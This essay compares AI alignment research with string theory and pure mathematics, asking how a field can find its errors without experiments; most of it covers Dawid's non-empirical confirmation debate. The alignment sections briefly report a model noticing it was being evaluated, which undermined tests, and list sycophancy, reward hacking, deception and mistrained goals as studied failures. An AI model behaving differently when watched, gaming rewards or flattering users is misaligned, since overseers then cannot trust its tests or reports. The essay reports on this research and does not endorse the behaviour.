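# What AI alignment research can learn from theory without experiment in physics, mathematics and philosophy

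## How a theory can be found wrong without an experiment

AI alignment is the effort to make an AI system pursue what its developers or users intend, even when the system is more capable than they are. Writers use the word in several ways. The glossary of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines alignment as a system's propensity to use its capabilities in line with human intentions, values or norms, without specifying whether these belong to a developer, a user, a community or a whole society. *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities* (2026) says that people often disagree about what they are trying to align, not just about the standard it should meet. In the most minimal sense that paper describes, an AI is aligned if it does what people want, so aligning it means making it better at carrying out tasks.

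How much of alignment researchers can test depends on how they define it. A common definition covers an AI's goals, values and behaviour. But according to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), most current research deals in practice with behaviour alone, because scientists still largely lack an understanding of what coherent goals or values today's systems have, if any. Researchers can test behaviour by training a model in a new way, giving it a thousand awkward requests and counting how often it does the wrong thing. Much alignment research works like this, and experiments can correct it as they do in any other laboratory subject.

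Alignment research is partly about systems more capable than the people in charge of them, and nobody can experiment on a system that hasn't been built. Even after such a system is built, the most informative experiment would be too dangerous to run. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, point out that developers cannot safely put an advanced AI where it could do serious harm and wait to see whether it does. Researchers instead test models for honesty, deliberately train models to misbehave, and use probes to read models' internal activity. Somebody then has to judge how much the results reveal about the more capable system, and no further measurement is available to check that judgement. The tests can also lose their value. Apollo Research, which evaluates AI models for deception, found that Anthropic's Claude 4.6 remarked on being under evaluation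 so often that Apollo did not think the results could give reliable evidence of alignment.

It would be too quick to conclude that experiments are useless here. Joe Carlsmith, in *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, an essay of 2025, says that he can be quite confident, from what he knows of Bob, that Bob will not stab him with a butcher's knife, and he can be confident of this before he hands Bob the knife. Empirical science predicts unobserved cases all the time. So the argument from the forbidden experiment needs an extra premise: that an AI's behaviour is likely to change when it first has a real chance to take over. (Whether that premise is true is, unhelpfully, one of the things that is hard to test.)

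Some alignment research, though, had no test available for its main claims when it appeared. In 2016 Scott Garrabrant and colleagues tried to formalise how a reasoner should assign probabilities to mathematical statements it has not yet proved or refuted. In 2018 Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed having two AIs debate a question before a human judge, as a way for people to supervise systems that know more than they do. In 2019 Evan Hubinger and colleagues analysed how training might produce a model that pursues a different goal from the one its training rewarded.

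Garrabrant's work belongs to agent foundations, the branch of alignment theory that seeks mathematical accounts of agents, goals and reasoning in general. Newton's *Principia* let people answer questions about moving bodies, and the Church–Turing thesis, which identifies what is computable with what a simple idealised machine can compute, let them work out the limits of computing. *My research agenda in agent foundations* describes the hope that a mathematical formulation of what it means to be an agent would do the same for powerful AI, but acknowledges that the field does not have one yet.

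### Data or a clear theory

Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist at the University of Texas at Austin known for his work on the theory of quantum computing, knew of this work from about 2006 but stayed out of it until 2022, when he took leave to work on AI safety at OpenAI. He had never dismissed the danger, but he explained later that year in a talk to students, *My AI Safety Lecture for UT Effective Altruism*, that he could grant the whole story about a superintelligent AI killing everyone and still want to ask, "What do you want me to do about it?" In his experience, he said, progress in any area of science requires experiment, or observation more generally, or, failing that, a rigorous mathematical theory.

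In the slides for his talk *Reform AI Alignment*, Aaronson (2023) asked for "something external to yourself that can tell you when you're wrong". This can be called an error signal. A failed prediction and a gap in a proof are both error signals.

Aaronson illustrated the point with two fields when he talked to the podcaster Daniel Filan in 2023. For decades quantum computing had almost no experiments on a scale that interested theorists like him. It progressed anyway because physicists and computer scientists had defined exactly what a quantum computer would be, so people could prove theorems about it. No mathematical theory explains much of the success of deep learning, the method behind today's AI, but its practitioners have enormous amounts of data and can try things. Aaronson wrote in his slides that "AI alignment had neither" until very recently.

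Aaronson worried that in a field with neither data nor a theory, where researchers never find out that they have taken a wrong path, influential leaders would determine which problems count as important. He saw a severe risk of "cult-like dynamics". He suggested looking for small pieces of the problem for which researchers do have data or a theory, and working on those. Language models such as GPT-3 had just made this much easier, since researchers could try a safety measure on a real system and see whether it worked.

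The criterion is a working scientist's rule of thumb, and his own best example makes theory look slightly more reliable than it is. The mathematics of quantum computing came out of quantum mechanics, which experimenters had been testing since the 1920s. Theorists could trust their definition of a quantum computer because it rested on those tests. Agent foundations has no similarly tested theory to build on, so a proof there can be flawless and still concern something that no real AI resembles.

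When Aaronson spoke at a workshop of the UK's AI safety institute in October 2025, he thought alignment had made some amazing progress, but that it was "almost entirely empirical". He described the obvious fear that ideas which merely happen to work will stop working against a superintelligence, so he wanted theorems. But he said in *Theory and AI Alignment* that he had a collection of separate problems and no systematic answer. One of these problems concerns Irving's debate proposal. Complexity theory, the study of how hard problems are to compute, has celebrated results on how a weak but honest checker can get the truth from a powerful and untrustworthy prover. All of them start from a precise mathematical statement for the two to argue over. Nobody knows how to write "this AI will be nice and will do what I want" as such a statement, and Aaronson wondered whether that is 90% of the problem.

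### Sorting research by how people check it

Carlsmith, a philosopher, starts from nearly the same two sources of correction and uses them to sort research into three kinds, according to how people evaluate it.

What he calls "number go up" work has a clear quantitative score, and the main question is whether it improved. Much of the research that makes AI more capable is like this; a standard score is how well a model predicts the next piece of internet text. Some alignment work fits too. In 2026 Anthropic had its model Claude devise and test remedies for ten known failures, from sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) to reward hacking (gaming the score instead of doing the task), and the automated research closed between 26% and 96% of the safety gap. On deception in one small model, Claude closed 85% on average across several runs, while methods proposed by six experienced safety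 researchers averaged 20%, though the researchers had no chance to revise their submissions. The choice of problem mattered a lot. Anthropic explained that many such failures already have public benchmarks, whereas a task like getting a model to reveal what it knows does not. Even with a benchmark, someone still has to decide whether a better score means a better-behaved model.

Carlsmith uses "normal science" for work that people evaluate with fuzzier questions, such as whether an experiment was good, whether a hypothesis fits the rest of the data, and what it predicts. He thinks humans have a fairly strong record on such questions, and he credits experimental feedback and formal methods, the kind of checking done in mathematics and logic. He counts mathematics as normal science, although mathematicians run few experiments, because they have strong, well-established ways of checking a proof.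 Some fields fit the category less clearly. Neuroscientists have limited access to the living brain, economists often cannot run controlled experiments, and theoretical physicists find it harder to settle a dispute when neither side makes a testable prediction.

The remaining kind is conceptual research, where the available method is to think and argue about the question, and no later answer shows who was right. Carlsmith's standard examples are philosophy, futurism and some political debate. Conceptual alignment research is the part of alignment research that people must judge mainly by argument, because neither experiment nor proof can settle it when they need to judge it.

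On Carlsmith's definition, whether research is "conceptual" depends on how others can evaluate it, not on the kind of thinking that went into it. Einstein's theory of relativity was one of the largest conceptual breakthroughs in physics, but it does not count as conceptual research, because other physicists could check its mathematics and test its predictions. Dull speculation about the politics of 2060 does count, because the facts that will one day settle it are not available to anyone who has to evaluate it now.

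Whether research counts as conceptual or empirical therefore depends on when it is done. Carlsmith says the debate proposal would have counted as empirical research if Irving and his colleagues had made it when they could test it immediately. A single paper can also be only partly conceptual. Suppose a researcher formally defines "agent" and proves a theorem about agents in that sense. Other people can check the proof, but no formal method can settle whether the definition captures what people meant by an agent. Carlsmith counts the question about the definition as conceptual, and he suspects that much of the value of formal alignment work is supposed to lie there.

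Alex Altair, who works in the field, is more optimistic about this. His 2025 essay *Agent foundations* compares the field to computer science, where people no longer had to check with reality to make progress on important questions once they had a definition of computation that captured what they wanted to engineer. That seems right about computation, but the argument depends heavily on having such a definition first.

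Aaronson and Carlsmith disagree about how bad it is to have no error signal. Aaronson told Filan that scientific progress is almost impossible without one. Carlsmith thinks that careful thought provides some signal, and that philosophy, ethics and politics have made progress. But he calls their record "pretty weak" compared with that of the sciences, and points to persistent disagreements that nobody knows how to resolve.

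### Four questions for any field

To compare fields, it helps to ask what reveals an error in each one, how quickly, to whom, and how serious the consequences are if everyone misses it. Asking only whether a field has an error signal is too coarse.

Even in physics, the time it takes to correct a mistake varies a good deal. Nineteenth-century physicists widely accepted the ether, a medium that was supposed to carry light waves, without evidence for it. Bowkis and colleagues credit Michelson and Morley's experiments in 1887 and Einstein's theory eighteen years later with forcing physicists to give up the idea. They argue that repeated attempts generally correct mistakes well where hypotheses are easy to test, as in physics, but less well where they are harder to test, as in psychology.

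Not every reader can see for themselves that a theory is wrong. A reader without the training to follow a string theory textbook has to rely on the reputation of the professors who wrote it and on its peer review, which are evidence more about the authors than about strings. Aaronson wanted alignment to make progress that the whole scientific community, or at least the whole AI community, could recognise, but the field was still some way from that. Carlsmith quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to write about the danger from AI, complaining that others had spent ten years arguing over whether to believe him or Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, and still could not tell who was right.

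A field can tolerate slow correction if its uncorrected errors do little harm, and this is where alignment seems least like an ordinary academic subject. Carlsmith observes that if a mistake spoils an attempt to make a model more capable, the training run fails and the developers try again. If the mistake is in a safety case, the structured argument that a system is safe to use, they may not get a second try. Bowkis and colleagues make the same point about any overall safety assessment, since one that is too optimistic can lead a developer to release a misaligned system before anyone finds the flaw.

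String theory describes elementary particles as tiny vibrating strings. No experiments bear directly on its questions, and Aaronson told Filan that the theory as a whole also lacks a clear mathematical definition. Specialists therefore find errors mainly in the pieces they can define exactly. Decades can pass without anyone finding out whether the theory is right, which uses up careers and research money. The philosopher Richard Dawid argues, however, that some trust in the theory can be justified without experiments.

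In pure mathematics, any specialist who reads a proof closely enough can find an error by spotting a gap. Proof assistants, software that checks every step of a proof written in a formal language, can now do this too. Finding an error may take an afternoon or many years. An uncaught mistake can undermine later theorems that rely on it, but it seldom hurts anyone outside mathematics.

In philosophy, the sign that a theory is wrong is usually a counterexample or an objection, and philosophers who don't accept it can keep the theory. Carlsmith finds that analytic philosophers agree reasonably well about which work is good, but much less about which answers are true. An error can last for centuries without anyone being able to say what harm it did. Of the three fields, he compares the untestable part of alignment to philosophy.

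## The dispute over trusting string theory without tests

Physics has two successful fundamental theories that do not fit together. Quantum field theory describes particles and every force except gravity, while Einstein's general relativity describes gravity. String theory would unite them, because each way its strings can vibrate corresponds to a different kind of particle, and one vibration behaves like a graviton, the particle that would carry gravity. Physicists first used strings to describe hadrons, the family of particles that includes the proton. *From Hadrons to Gravitons via Strings* (2024) recounts how string theory then received little attention for a decade before suddenly becoming mainstream in 1984.

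Forty years later, string theory still has no experimental evidence. Nowry (2024), in *The Shortcomings of Extra-Empirical Justifications for String Theory*, puts the energy at which strings should appear at around 10¹⁶ TeV. (One TeV is roughly the energy of a flying mosquito, packed into a single particle.) That is roughly 770 trillion times the 13 TeV or so reached by the Large Hadron Collider, the most powerful accelerator ever built.

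The theory also has an enormous number of solutions. It needs extra dimensions of space, curled up too tightly to see, and their shape determines which particles and forces exist. A physicist's blog post, 4gravitons' *Who Needs Non-Empirical Confirmation?*, mentions estimates of 10⁵⁰⁰ possible descriptions of the world. Peter Woit, a Columbia mathematician and one of the theory's best-known critics, thinks physicists could discard every solution that disagrees with present data and probably still have enough left to match almost any new result (quoted in experimentalmath.info's *Data vs theory*).

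Physicists also cannot work out the right solution from first principles. *Realism and Ontology in Quantum Mechanics and String Theory* (2025) points out that nobody knows the theory's fundamental equations of motion. Physicists have only a set of approximations and some remarkable relations between them. A bigger collider would therefore not be enough to test the theory, because they would also have to finish it to know what it predicts.

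### Dawid's three arguments

Many of the people who know string theory best have trusted it without tests. Richard Dawid, a philosopher of science with a doctorate in theoretical physics, told the magazine 3:16 AM in *String theory and post-empiricism* that this was unusual, because physicists had developed most of their fundamental frameworks to explain existing observations or had tested them soon afterwards. He thought the last fundamental theory to win so much trust without a test was arguably atomism, in the seventeenth and eighteenth centuries.

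In his 2013 book *String Theory and the Scientific Method*, Dawid defends this trust by appealing to what he calls non-empirical confirmation, which is support for a theory from facts about the research process rather than from data the theory predicts. A laboratory measurement that matched a number predicted by string theory would be ordinary evidence. String theory does not predict that physicists will struggle to find a rival to it, but Dawid argues in *The Significance of Non-Empirical Confirmation in Fundamental Physics* (2017) that their struggle is still an observation about the world and makes the theory more likely to be right.

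He uses "right" to mean viable, which is weaker than true. He calls a theory viable if it agrees with all the data that anyone could collect within some range, such as all collisions up to a certain energy. He prefers viability to truth because some of the most successful theories in physics are, strictly speaking, false. For example, the Standard Model, the accepted theory of particles, leaves out gravity and so cannot be the final theory.

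Dawid relies on three arguments. The no-alternatives argument starts from scientists' failure to find another theory that solves the same problem, despite a long and hard search. The argument from unexpected explanation applies when a theory built to solve one problem turns out to solve others. String theorists cite the entropy of black holes, which nobody was trying to explain when work on the theory began. The meta-inductive argument relies on the field's record, in which earlier theories that met the same conditions tended to pass their tests when the tests finally came. Dawid's main example is the Standard Model.

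The hypothesis that very few theories could do the job would account for all three. If it is true, it is no surprise that a search for rivals fails, or that theories in the field keep passing tests, since physicists had few wrong theories to pick. Unexpected explanation would follow too, because if a field has many problems and only a handful of possible theories, each theory will have to solve several problems, including some that its inventors never considered. If there were thousands of possible theories, there would be no reason to expect this.

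Dawid does not think any of the three arguments is strong enough alone. Physicists may have failed to find a rival because they weren't clever enough. A theory may solve extra problems because those problems are connected in some deeper way unrelated to the theory. And the good record of earlier theories is weak evidence if the new theory is unlike them. But he thinks the arguments make up for each other's weaknesses. If physicists were simply bad at finding rivals, their favoured theories should have failed more often in the past, so a good record counts against that explanation. String theory is so much harder than its predecessors that Dawid thinks it needs all three arguments.

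He is stricter about other kinds of support than his critics sometimes suggest. He does not count a theory's elegance or a famous physicist's gut feeling as support, since nobody can measure them and neither involves any observation of the world outside the theory. He also doubts that inspiring new mathematics does much to support a theory.

### How much a failed search is worth

Dawid, Hartmann and Sprenger (2014) turned the first of these arguments into a theorem in *The No Alternatives Argument*. They used the Bayesian framework, in which probabilities are degrees of belief and evidence confirms a theory if it makes the theory more probable, however slightly.

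Let T be the claim that the theory agrees with all past and future observations, and let F be the observation that scientists have found no alternative to it. Y is the number of alternatives that fit the existing data, meet the same theoretical requirements and make different predictions about future experiments. D is the difficulty of the problem, which includes the limits of the scientists' abilities and equipment. The theorem has five conditions:

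1. For someone who already knows Y, learning F changes nothing about the probability of T.
2. D and Y are independent of each other.
3. More alternatives never make a failed search more likely, and greater difficulty never makes it less likely.
4. More alternatives never make T more likely.
5. The number of alternatives is uncertain. At least two values of Y are possible, and with the larger one both T and (at some level of difficulty) a failed search are strictly less likely.

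It follows that P(T | F) > P(T), so the failed search confirms the theory. To see why, write yᵢ for the probability that there are exactly i alternatives and dⱼ for the probability that the difficulty is j. Let tᵢ be the probability of T given i alternatives, and fᵢⱼ the probability of F given i alternatives and difficulty j. Then

P(T and F) − P(T)P(F) = ½ Σ dⱼ yᵢ yₖ (tᵢ − tₖ)(fᵢⱼ − fₖⱼ),

where the sum runs over all i, j and k. Both brackets compare i alternatives with k alternatives, and both t and f can only fall as the number grows. The brackets therefore never have opposite signs, no term is negative, and the last condition makes at least one term positive.

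The theorem holds even for someone who thinks there might be infinitely many alternatives, as long as they aren't certain of it. But it guarantees only that the probability rises, and the rise could be tiny.

Hartmann (2016), in *Assessing Scientific Theories*, presented a simplified version at Caltech that is easy to try with numbers. Suppose a theory has no rivals with probability 0.2, in which case it is true. Otherwise, with probability 0.8, it has three equally good rivals and a 0.25 chance of being the true one. Before anyone searches for rivals, the theory's probability is 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.25 = 0.40.

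Physicists then search for rivals and find none. If they would miss existing rivals half the time, the chance of finding none was 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.6. The probability that there are no rivals rises from 0.2 to 0.2/0.6, or one third, and the theory's probability rises to 0.50. If they would miss existing rivals 95% of the time, the theory's probability is only 0.41. Thirty years without finding a rival is therefore hardly evidence for the theory if physicists would almost certainly have missed any that existed.

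The searchers also don't know how good they are at finding rivals. Suppose they think the problem is equally likely to be of an easier kind, where they miss rivals half the time, or a harder kind, where they miss them 95% of the time. After finding nothing, they should raise the theory's probability from 0.40 to 0.44, and the probability that the problem is the harder kind from 0.50 to 0.62. Dawid and colleagues acknowledge this. A failed search can be better evidence that the problem is too hard for current science than that the theory is right, depending on probabilities that different scientists will set differently.

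The philosopher Tushar Menon's central objection is that Dawid has to show that the confirmation is more than negligible, and, Menon argues, has not done so. The amount of confirmation depends heavily on the starting probabilities. If the chance of there being no rivals were 0.02 instead of 0.2, a search that misses rivals half the time would raise the theory's probability only from about 0.27 to 0.28. Dawid replies in *Does the No Alternatives Argument Need Gerrymandering to Be Significant?* that the starting probabilities he needs are plausible in a successful research field. That may well be right, but it means that the argument depends mostly on the field's record, and less on the theorem than it seems to.

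### Evidence or moved goalposts

George Ellis, a mathematician who works on cosmology, and the astrophysicist Joe Silk thought that all this put physics in danger. In *Defend the integrity of physics*, Ellis and Silk (2014) accused Dawid of changing the standard for believing a theory. They argued that belief should grow when observations support a theory, and that Dawid was letting it grow when theorists made discoveries about their own theories. They listed attractive ideas that experiments had ruled out, including the steady-state universe, which had no beginning, and the SU(5) theory, which would have merged three of the four fundamental forces.

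They added that nobody can know string theory has no alternatives, since physicists may not have found them yet. There might not even be a unified theory to find, if gravity is different in kind from the other forces. They wanted a theory's supporters to say what observation would make them give it up, and would not call the theory scientific if there was none. Journals could then file untestable work under mathematics.

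Part of this dispute is about the meaning of "confirmation". Most physicists call a theory confirmed when experiments have established it beyond reasonable doubt. Dawid was using the word in the Bayesian sense, in which anything that raises a theory's probability confirms it. He states that non-empirical confirmation has never settled a question in any science and that he does not expect it to.

Dawid's more interesting reply is that ordinary experiments depend on the same reasoning. *Non-Empirical But Scientific* (2017), a letter to the journal *Inference*, uses the example of the discovery in the late 1990s that the universe's expansion is speeding up. Two teams measured the brightness of distant exploding stars. Hardly anyone doubted the measurements, but physicists spent several years ruling out other explanations, or at least making them look unlikely, before they agreed on acceleration.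 At some point they had to infer, from the lack of a good alternative explanation, that none existed. Dawid argues that if this inference has some value when there are data, it must also have some value when there are none.

Ellis replied that he liked this defence and added the example of gravitational waves, which physicists had good theoretical reasons to believe in long before anyone detected them. The two men's views ended up closer than their reputations suggest. Both see a special problem with the multiverse, the idea that there are countless other universes, because nobody could ever check whether Dawid's kind of reasoning works for things that are untestable in principle.

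Dawid seems to be right on the narrow point that a failed search for alternatives is some evidence for a theory. But the astronomers were looking for other explanations of a measurement they already had, and they could test many of them one by one. String theorists have no such measurement, and they are searching among all possible theories of quantum gravity.

Carlo Rovelli, a physicist who helped create a rival theory of gravity, accepts that scientists use arguments like Dawid's. In *The dangers of non-empirical confirmation*, Rovelli (2016) notes that Kepler trusted Copernicus before the new astronomy made better predictions than the old. He objects that a sliding scale of probability hides the difference between theories people can rely on and theories they can't. We trust our lives to Newtonian mechanics every day, but no sensible person would do that with a prediction from string theory.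 Dawid again replies that he never claimed otherwise. Still, Rovelli had reason to worry about how others would use the argument. He cites Joseph Polchinski, a prominent string theorist, who put the probability that string theory is correct at 98.5%.

### Whether physicists would have found a rival

Rovelli's own theory, loop quantum gravity, applies quantum mechanics to space and time without using strings or trying to unify the forces. Its supporters also call it "the only game in town". Rovelli thinks both groups are correct given their assumptions, and he sees this as the problem, because any theory has no alternatives if the assumptions are strict enough. Hartmann accepts much of this. He lists loop quantum gravity as a case where scientists set different requirements for a theory, and says the no-alternatives argument convinces only people who agree on the requirements.

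Woit (2014), in *String Theory and Post-Empiricism*, takes the argument seriously and thinks a modest version of it is the best case for string theory. In this version, ideas that extend current physics without running into contradictions are rare, so they deserve attention until something better turns up. He finds the argument weak as a reason for belief, because scientists stuck on a hard problem never have an alternative to some flawed idea until somebody solves the problem.

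Woit and Dawid also disagree about the Higgs boson, Dawid's favourite example of success. Physicists proposed the mechanism behind it in 1964 and found the particle in 2012. Long before the discovery, almost all of them believed that something of the kind existed. Stockholm University's *To trust or not to trust theories in contemporary cosmology* quotes Dawid's explanation that the Standard Model could not account for the masses of particles without the mechanism, and that no other satisfactory explanation was in sight. Woit answers that there were plenty of alternatives, such as technicolor, in which the Higgs is not a fundamental particle. He argues that the Higgs stood out because it belonged to a theory that experimenters had already tested exhaustively.

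The number of rivals the Higgs had depends on how one counts them. Dawid and colleagues say that physicists trusted the general mechanism but had no particular faith in any one version of it, including versions where the Higgs has smaller parts. Counted this way, some of Woit's alternatives are variants of the same idea. But this only partly helps Dawid's argument, because it doesn't answer Woit's other point that the Higgs was the missing piece of a theory with overwhelming experimental support, while string theory has no experimental support of its own.

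If nearly all the talented people in a field work on one theory, they will find few others. *No alternative to proliferation* (2017) concludes that where tests are scarce, physicists should deliberately develop more rival theories. Dawid (2020), in *Meta-Empirical Confirmation*, agrees, and says his view is a reason to pursue rival programmes and not to suppress them. His argument commits him to this because, in the worked example, the evidence is only as good as the search for alternatives. A community that neglects the alternatives therefore weakens the main argument for its own theory.

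Woit accepts that physics needs new ways to judge ideas when experiments are out of reach, and he suggests learning from mathematicians, who have a long tradition of distinguishing promising speculation from empty speculation. But he wants strong safeguards against wishful thinking and groupthink, and he finds none in Dawid's proposal.

### The record of earlier theories

So a lot depends on the claim that theories like string theory have usually turned out well. *String theory, Einstein, and the identity of physics* (2021) questions whether general relativity is one of those theories. Einstein checked it against existing data on Mercury's orbit as he developed it, and there were other theories of gravity at the time.

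Woit finds a contradiction in Dawid's appeal to particle physicists' track record. Dawid says that they have been right before, but also that physics has entered a new era in which the old tests are unavailable. If conditions have changed that much, past success may not be a guide to the new era. Dawid answers with the argument from unexpected explanation. When a theory keeps solving problems it wasn't designed to solve, he takes this as a sign that physicists still understand what they are doing, even under more difficult conditions.

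The record of earlier theories' successes may also add no new support for string theory. String theory has to reproduce the successful predictions of the theories it extends, and physicists already give it credit for those in the ordinary way, so citing the record may just count the same credit twice. On Dawid's account, the record instead shows how good physicists are at telling when a theory has few rivals. That answer is coherent, but it depends on physicists' success rate, which can't be measured without counting their failures as well as their successes.

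The ether is the most awkward failed theory for Dawid's arguments. Nowry argues that if they support string theory, they would have supported Henri Poincaré's theory of the ether equally well. A physicist in 1900 could have made all of them for the ether. Every other known wave travelled through something, so nobody had a good alternative to a medium for light. The ether also tied together light, electricity and magnetism, and wave theories had an excellent record. Einstein then got rid of the ether by giving up assumptions about space and time that hardly anyone had thought to question.

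An offshoot of the ether theory resembled string theory even more closely. In 1867 Lord Kelvin proposed that atoms were knotted vortices in the ether, so that one simple substance would account for all the elements. The theory was beautiful, attracted good mathematicians for about two decades, and started the systematic study of knots, but it was wrong. Ellis and Silk list it among the elegant ideas that led researchers astray. In *Fundamental Theories and Epistemic Shifts*, the historian Kragh (2017) discusses it as a possible analogue of string theory. Kragh thinks history can help physicists in this dispute, but only indirectly.

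Cases like these don't refute Dawid, because he claims only that non-empirical arguments raise a theory's probability. In his letter to *Inference* he says that whenever experiments refute a theory those arguments had favoured, trust in the arguments should fall too. This makes his method testable, at least slowly. But nobody seems to have gone through the history of physics and counted the successes and failures. Each side has picked a handful of examples that suit it (the Higgs, gravitational waves and atoms for Dawid; the ether, vortex atoms and SU(5) against him). Without a count, any probability assigned to string theory on the basis of this record is close to a guess.

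### The particles that did not appear

Superstring theory, the version of string theory that physicists take seriously as a description of the world, relies on supersymmetry, a symmetry that gives every known particle a partner. Many physicists expected the Large Hadron Collider to find some of these partners, but it has not found any.

Rovelli argues on simple Bayesian grounds that failing to find the partners has to lower confidence in string theory, because finding them would have raised everyone's confidence. He also cites other failed predictions by string theorists, including changes to the law of gravity below a millimetre and black holes at the collider, and he thinks confidence should have dropped dramatically.

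Confidence in string theory should certainly have dropped when the Large Hadron Collider found no supersymmetric partner particles, but the size of the drop depends on how firmly the theory predicted them. Suppose a physicist gave string theory a 40% probability, and thought the collider had a 50% chance of finding partners if the theory was true and a 30% chance if it wasn't. Finding none should lower the physicist's probability to 32%. String theory does not fix the energy at which the partners appear, so its defenders can say the particles are too heavy for this collider to produce. Ellis and Silk complained in 2014 that defenders could always say this.

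Dawid has not changed his mind, and writes in a recent essay, *String theory can survive even without empirical evidence*, that the arguments for the theory look no weaker than they did 25 years ago. This seems to conflict with his own rule about refuted predictions, unless he thinks string theory never really predicted light partners.

That argument has some merit, because the prediction of light partners came largely from a separate principle called naturalness, which holds that a good theory should not need its numbers tuned to extraordinary precision. The mass of the Higgs boson seems to need such tuning, and light partners would have removed the need.

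In her 2018 book *Lost in Math*, the theoretical physicist Sabine Hossenfelder argued that physicists had come to prefer simple, natural and elegant theories and had started treating these preferences as if they were evidence. She looked for a mathematical basis for them and, in a passage that Nowry quotes, reported that each one "brought back subjective, human values". She had earlier dismissed "post-empirical science" as a contradiction in terms.

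Dawid partly agrees, since he refuses to count elegance as confirmation. When Hossenfelder criticised him on her blog in 2014, he replied that, under certain conditions, a field's record of many confirmed theories can make an untested theory in that field more probable. But this may not help with naturalness. *What Naturalness Measures* (2026) argues that Dawid's reasoning can support only the part of naturalness with a precise structural meaning, which was never in dispute, and not the aesthetic part.

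Physicists trusted naturalness too much, or at least the version that predicted new particles at the Large Hadron Collider. They learned this by building the collider and failing to find the particles. Many of them had thought the arguments for the prediction were strong.

### A disagreement about 317,206,375 curves

String theorists have had one major success that was checked independently, and it was in pure mathematics. It concerns the quintic threefold, the shape formed by the solutions of a single equation of degree five. The shape has six ordinary dimensions, and string theorists were interested in it as a possible form for the curled-up dimensions of space.

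Mathematicians had long wanted to count the curves that fit on it. Nineteenth-century methods give 2,875 straight lines. In 1986 Sheldon Katz counted the conics, curves of degree two such as circles and ellipses, and got 609,250. Curves of degree three were much harder to count.

Physicists had noticed that two different shapes for the hidden dimensions can produce exactly the same physics, a relation they called mirror symmetry. A calculation that is hopeless on one shape can be manageable on its mirror. In 1991 Philip Candelas, Xenia de la Ossa, Paul Green and Linda Parkes used this to find a formula that predicted the number of curves of every degree. It gave the known answers for lines and conics, and 317,206,375 for cubics.

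Two Norwegian mathematicians, Geir Ellingsrud and Stein Arilde Strømme, had meanwhile counted the cubics by established methods, using a computer program, and got 2,682,549,425. The two groups compared results at a meeting in Berkeley that year. Suspicion fell on the physicists, who had no proof and whose method depended on a symmetry that nobody could state rigorously. But that summer Ellingsrud and Strømme found a mistake in their program. After they fixed it, they got 317,206,375, the same number as the physicists.

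Mathematicians proved the physicists' formula within a few years. Alexander Givental published a proof in 1996, and Bong Lian, Kefeng Liu and Shing-Tung Yau published another in 1997.

People who defend string theory like to tell this story. The check worked because two groups used unrelated methods to calculate the same whole number and got different answers, so one of them had to be wrong and both had a reason to look for the mistake. Neither group needed an experiment, and the error lasted only months.

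The result makes it very hard to dismiss string theory as empty speculation. But it is evidence about the mathematics of strings, and would be equally true in a universe without them. Dawid, who might have welcomed the support, sees no clear route from mathematical fertility to viability, because a theory that describes a world more complicated than ours could inspire even more mathematics than a correct one. Kelvin's vortex theory of atoms is another reason for caution, since it failed but the mathematics of knots survived.

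### The dispute in 2025 and 2026

The argument has become quieter. According to Dawid, string theorists were highly confident in the 1990s and expected to complete the theory soon, but in the early 2000s rival physicists pushed back in public. String theorists now tend to defend the theory as worth working on and say less about whether it is correct.

The 4gravitons post argued some years ago that almost no string theorists assume in their daily work that string theory is true. Most use it as a mathematical tool for relating and inventing quantum field theories, and only a minority try to describe the real world with it. If that is right, Dawid has carefully defended a belief that most string theorists don't need. But using the theory mainly as a mathematical tool has a drawback. *That Damned Equation. Rigour, Credit Attribution, and the Wheeler-DeWitt Equation 1962-1967* (2026) observes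 that string theory has aligned itself with pure mathematics, with rigour as the main measure of success, and that this seems to be a move away from the older partnership between mathematics and experiment.

Some physicists are trying to find a stronger argument for string theory than the failure to find alternatives. They write down general requirements for how particles should scatter off one another and work out which theories can meet them. In the 2025 paper *Strings from Almost Nothing*, Clifford Cheung, Grant Remmen and colleagues assumed, among other things, that scattering dies away extremely fast at high energies. They did not assume strings, but they arrived at the scattering formulas of string theory, the first of which dates from 1968.

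This is a better argument than a failed search because a derivation also covers theories that nobody has thought of, which removes the worry in the worked example that physicists would have missed a rival. Rovelli's objection still applies, since the derivation shows only that strings are the sole option for someone who accepts its requirements. The derivation also covers only the simplest approximation to the scattering. But the disagreement is now about a short list of explicit assumptions, which is clearly better than arguing about whether physicists have been clever enough.

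Others have looked to cosmology for data. In March 2025 the team behind the Dark Energy Spectroscopic Instrument, which maps millions of galaxies, reported hints that dark energy, the cause of the universe's accelerating expansion, is weakening. Cumrun Vafa and other string theorists had reason to expect some change, because they had argued since 2018 that a constant positive dark energy is probably impossible in string theory. Vafa and colleagues soon fitted a model motivated by string theory to the new data.

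This does not count as a successful test of string theory. The hints fell short of the certainty that physicists require for a discovery, and plenty of theories without strings also allow dark energy to change. The claim that string theory forbids constant dark energy is a conjecture, and other string theorists have published constructions that seem to produce it. If dark energy turns out to be constant, that will be strong evidence against Vafa's conjecture, but string theory itself will probably survive.

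## How mathematics finds its errors, and when it has not

Woit wanted physicists to learn from mathematicians how to judge ideas that experiments cannot test. In *Theoretical mathematics*, Jaffe and Quinn (1993) argue that proof does for mathematics what experiment does for the natural sciences. Proof makes claims reliable, and looking for a proof often reveals something new.

The physicist Richard Feynman liked to tease mathematicians about their insistence on proof, and was content to test a mathematical statement on a few well-chosen cases. The prime numbers show why mathematicians want more. A standard formula, the logarithmic integral, slightly overestimates the number of primes below x for every x that anyone has tried. In 1914 J. E. Littlewood proved that it switches between overestimating and underestimating infinitely often. Nobody has yet found a specific number where the formula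 gives an underestimate, so someone who relied on test cases would still wrongly believe that it always overestimates.

### What can catch a bad proof

A proof is a chain of steps that leads from axioms, definitions and earlier theorems to a new statement. Authors leave out most of the steps because specialists can fill them in, but mistakes in the missing steps can go unnoticed. *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) gives a simple example. Suppose someone tries to prove that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1 by factoring it as (x − 1)(x + 1)² and saying that both factors are non-negative. The claim is true, but the proof is wrong. At x = 0 the expression equals 1, while the factorisation gives −1. The correct factorisation is (x + 1)(x − 1)². Many errors in published mathematics are also in proofs of true theorems.

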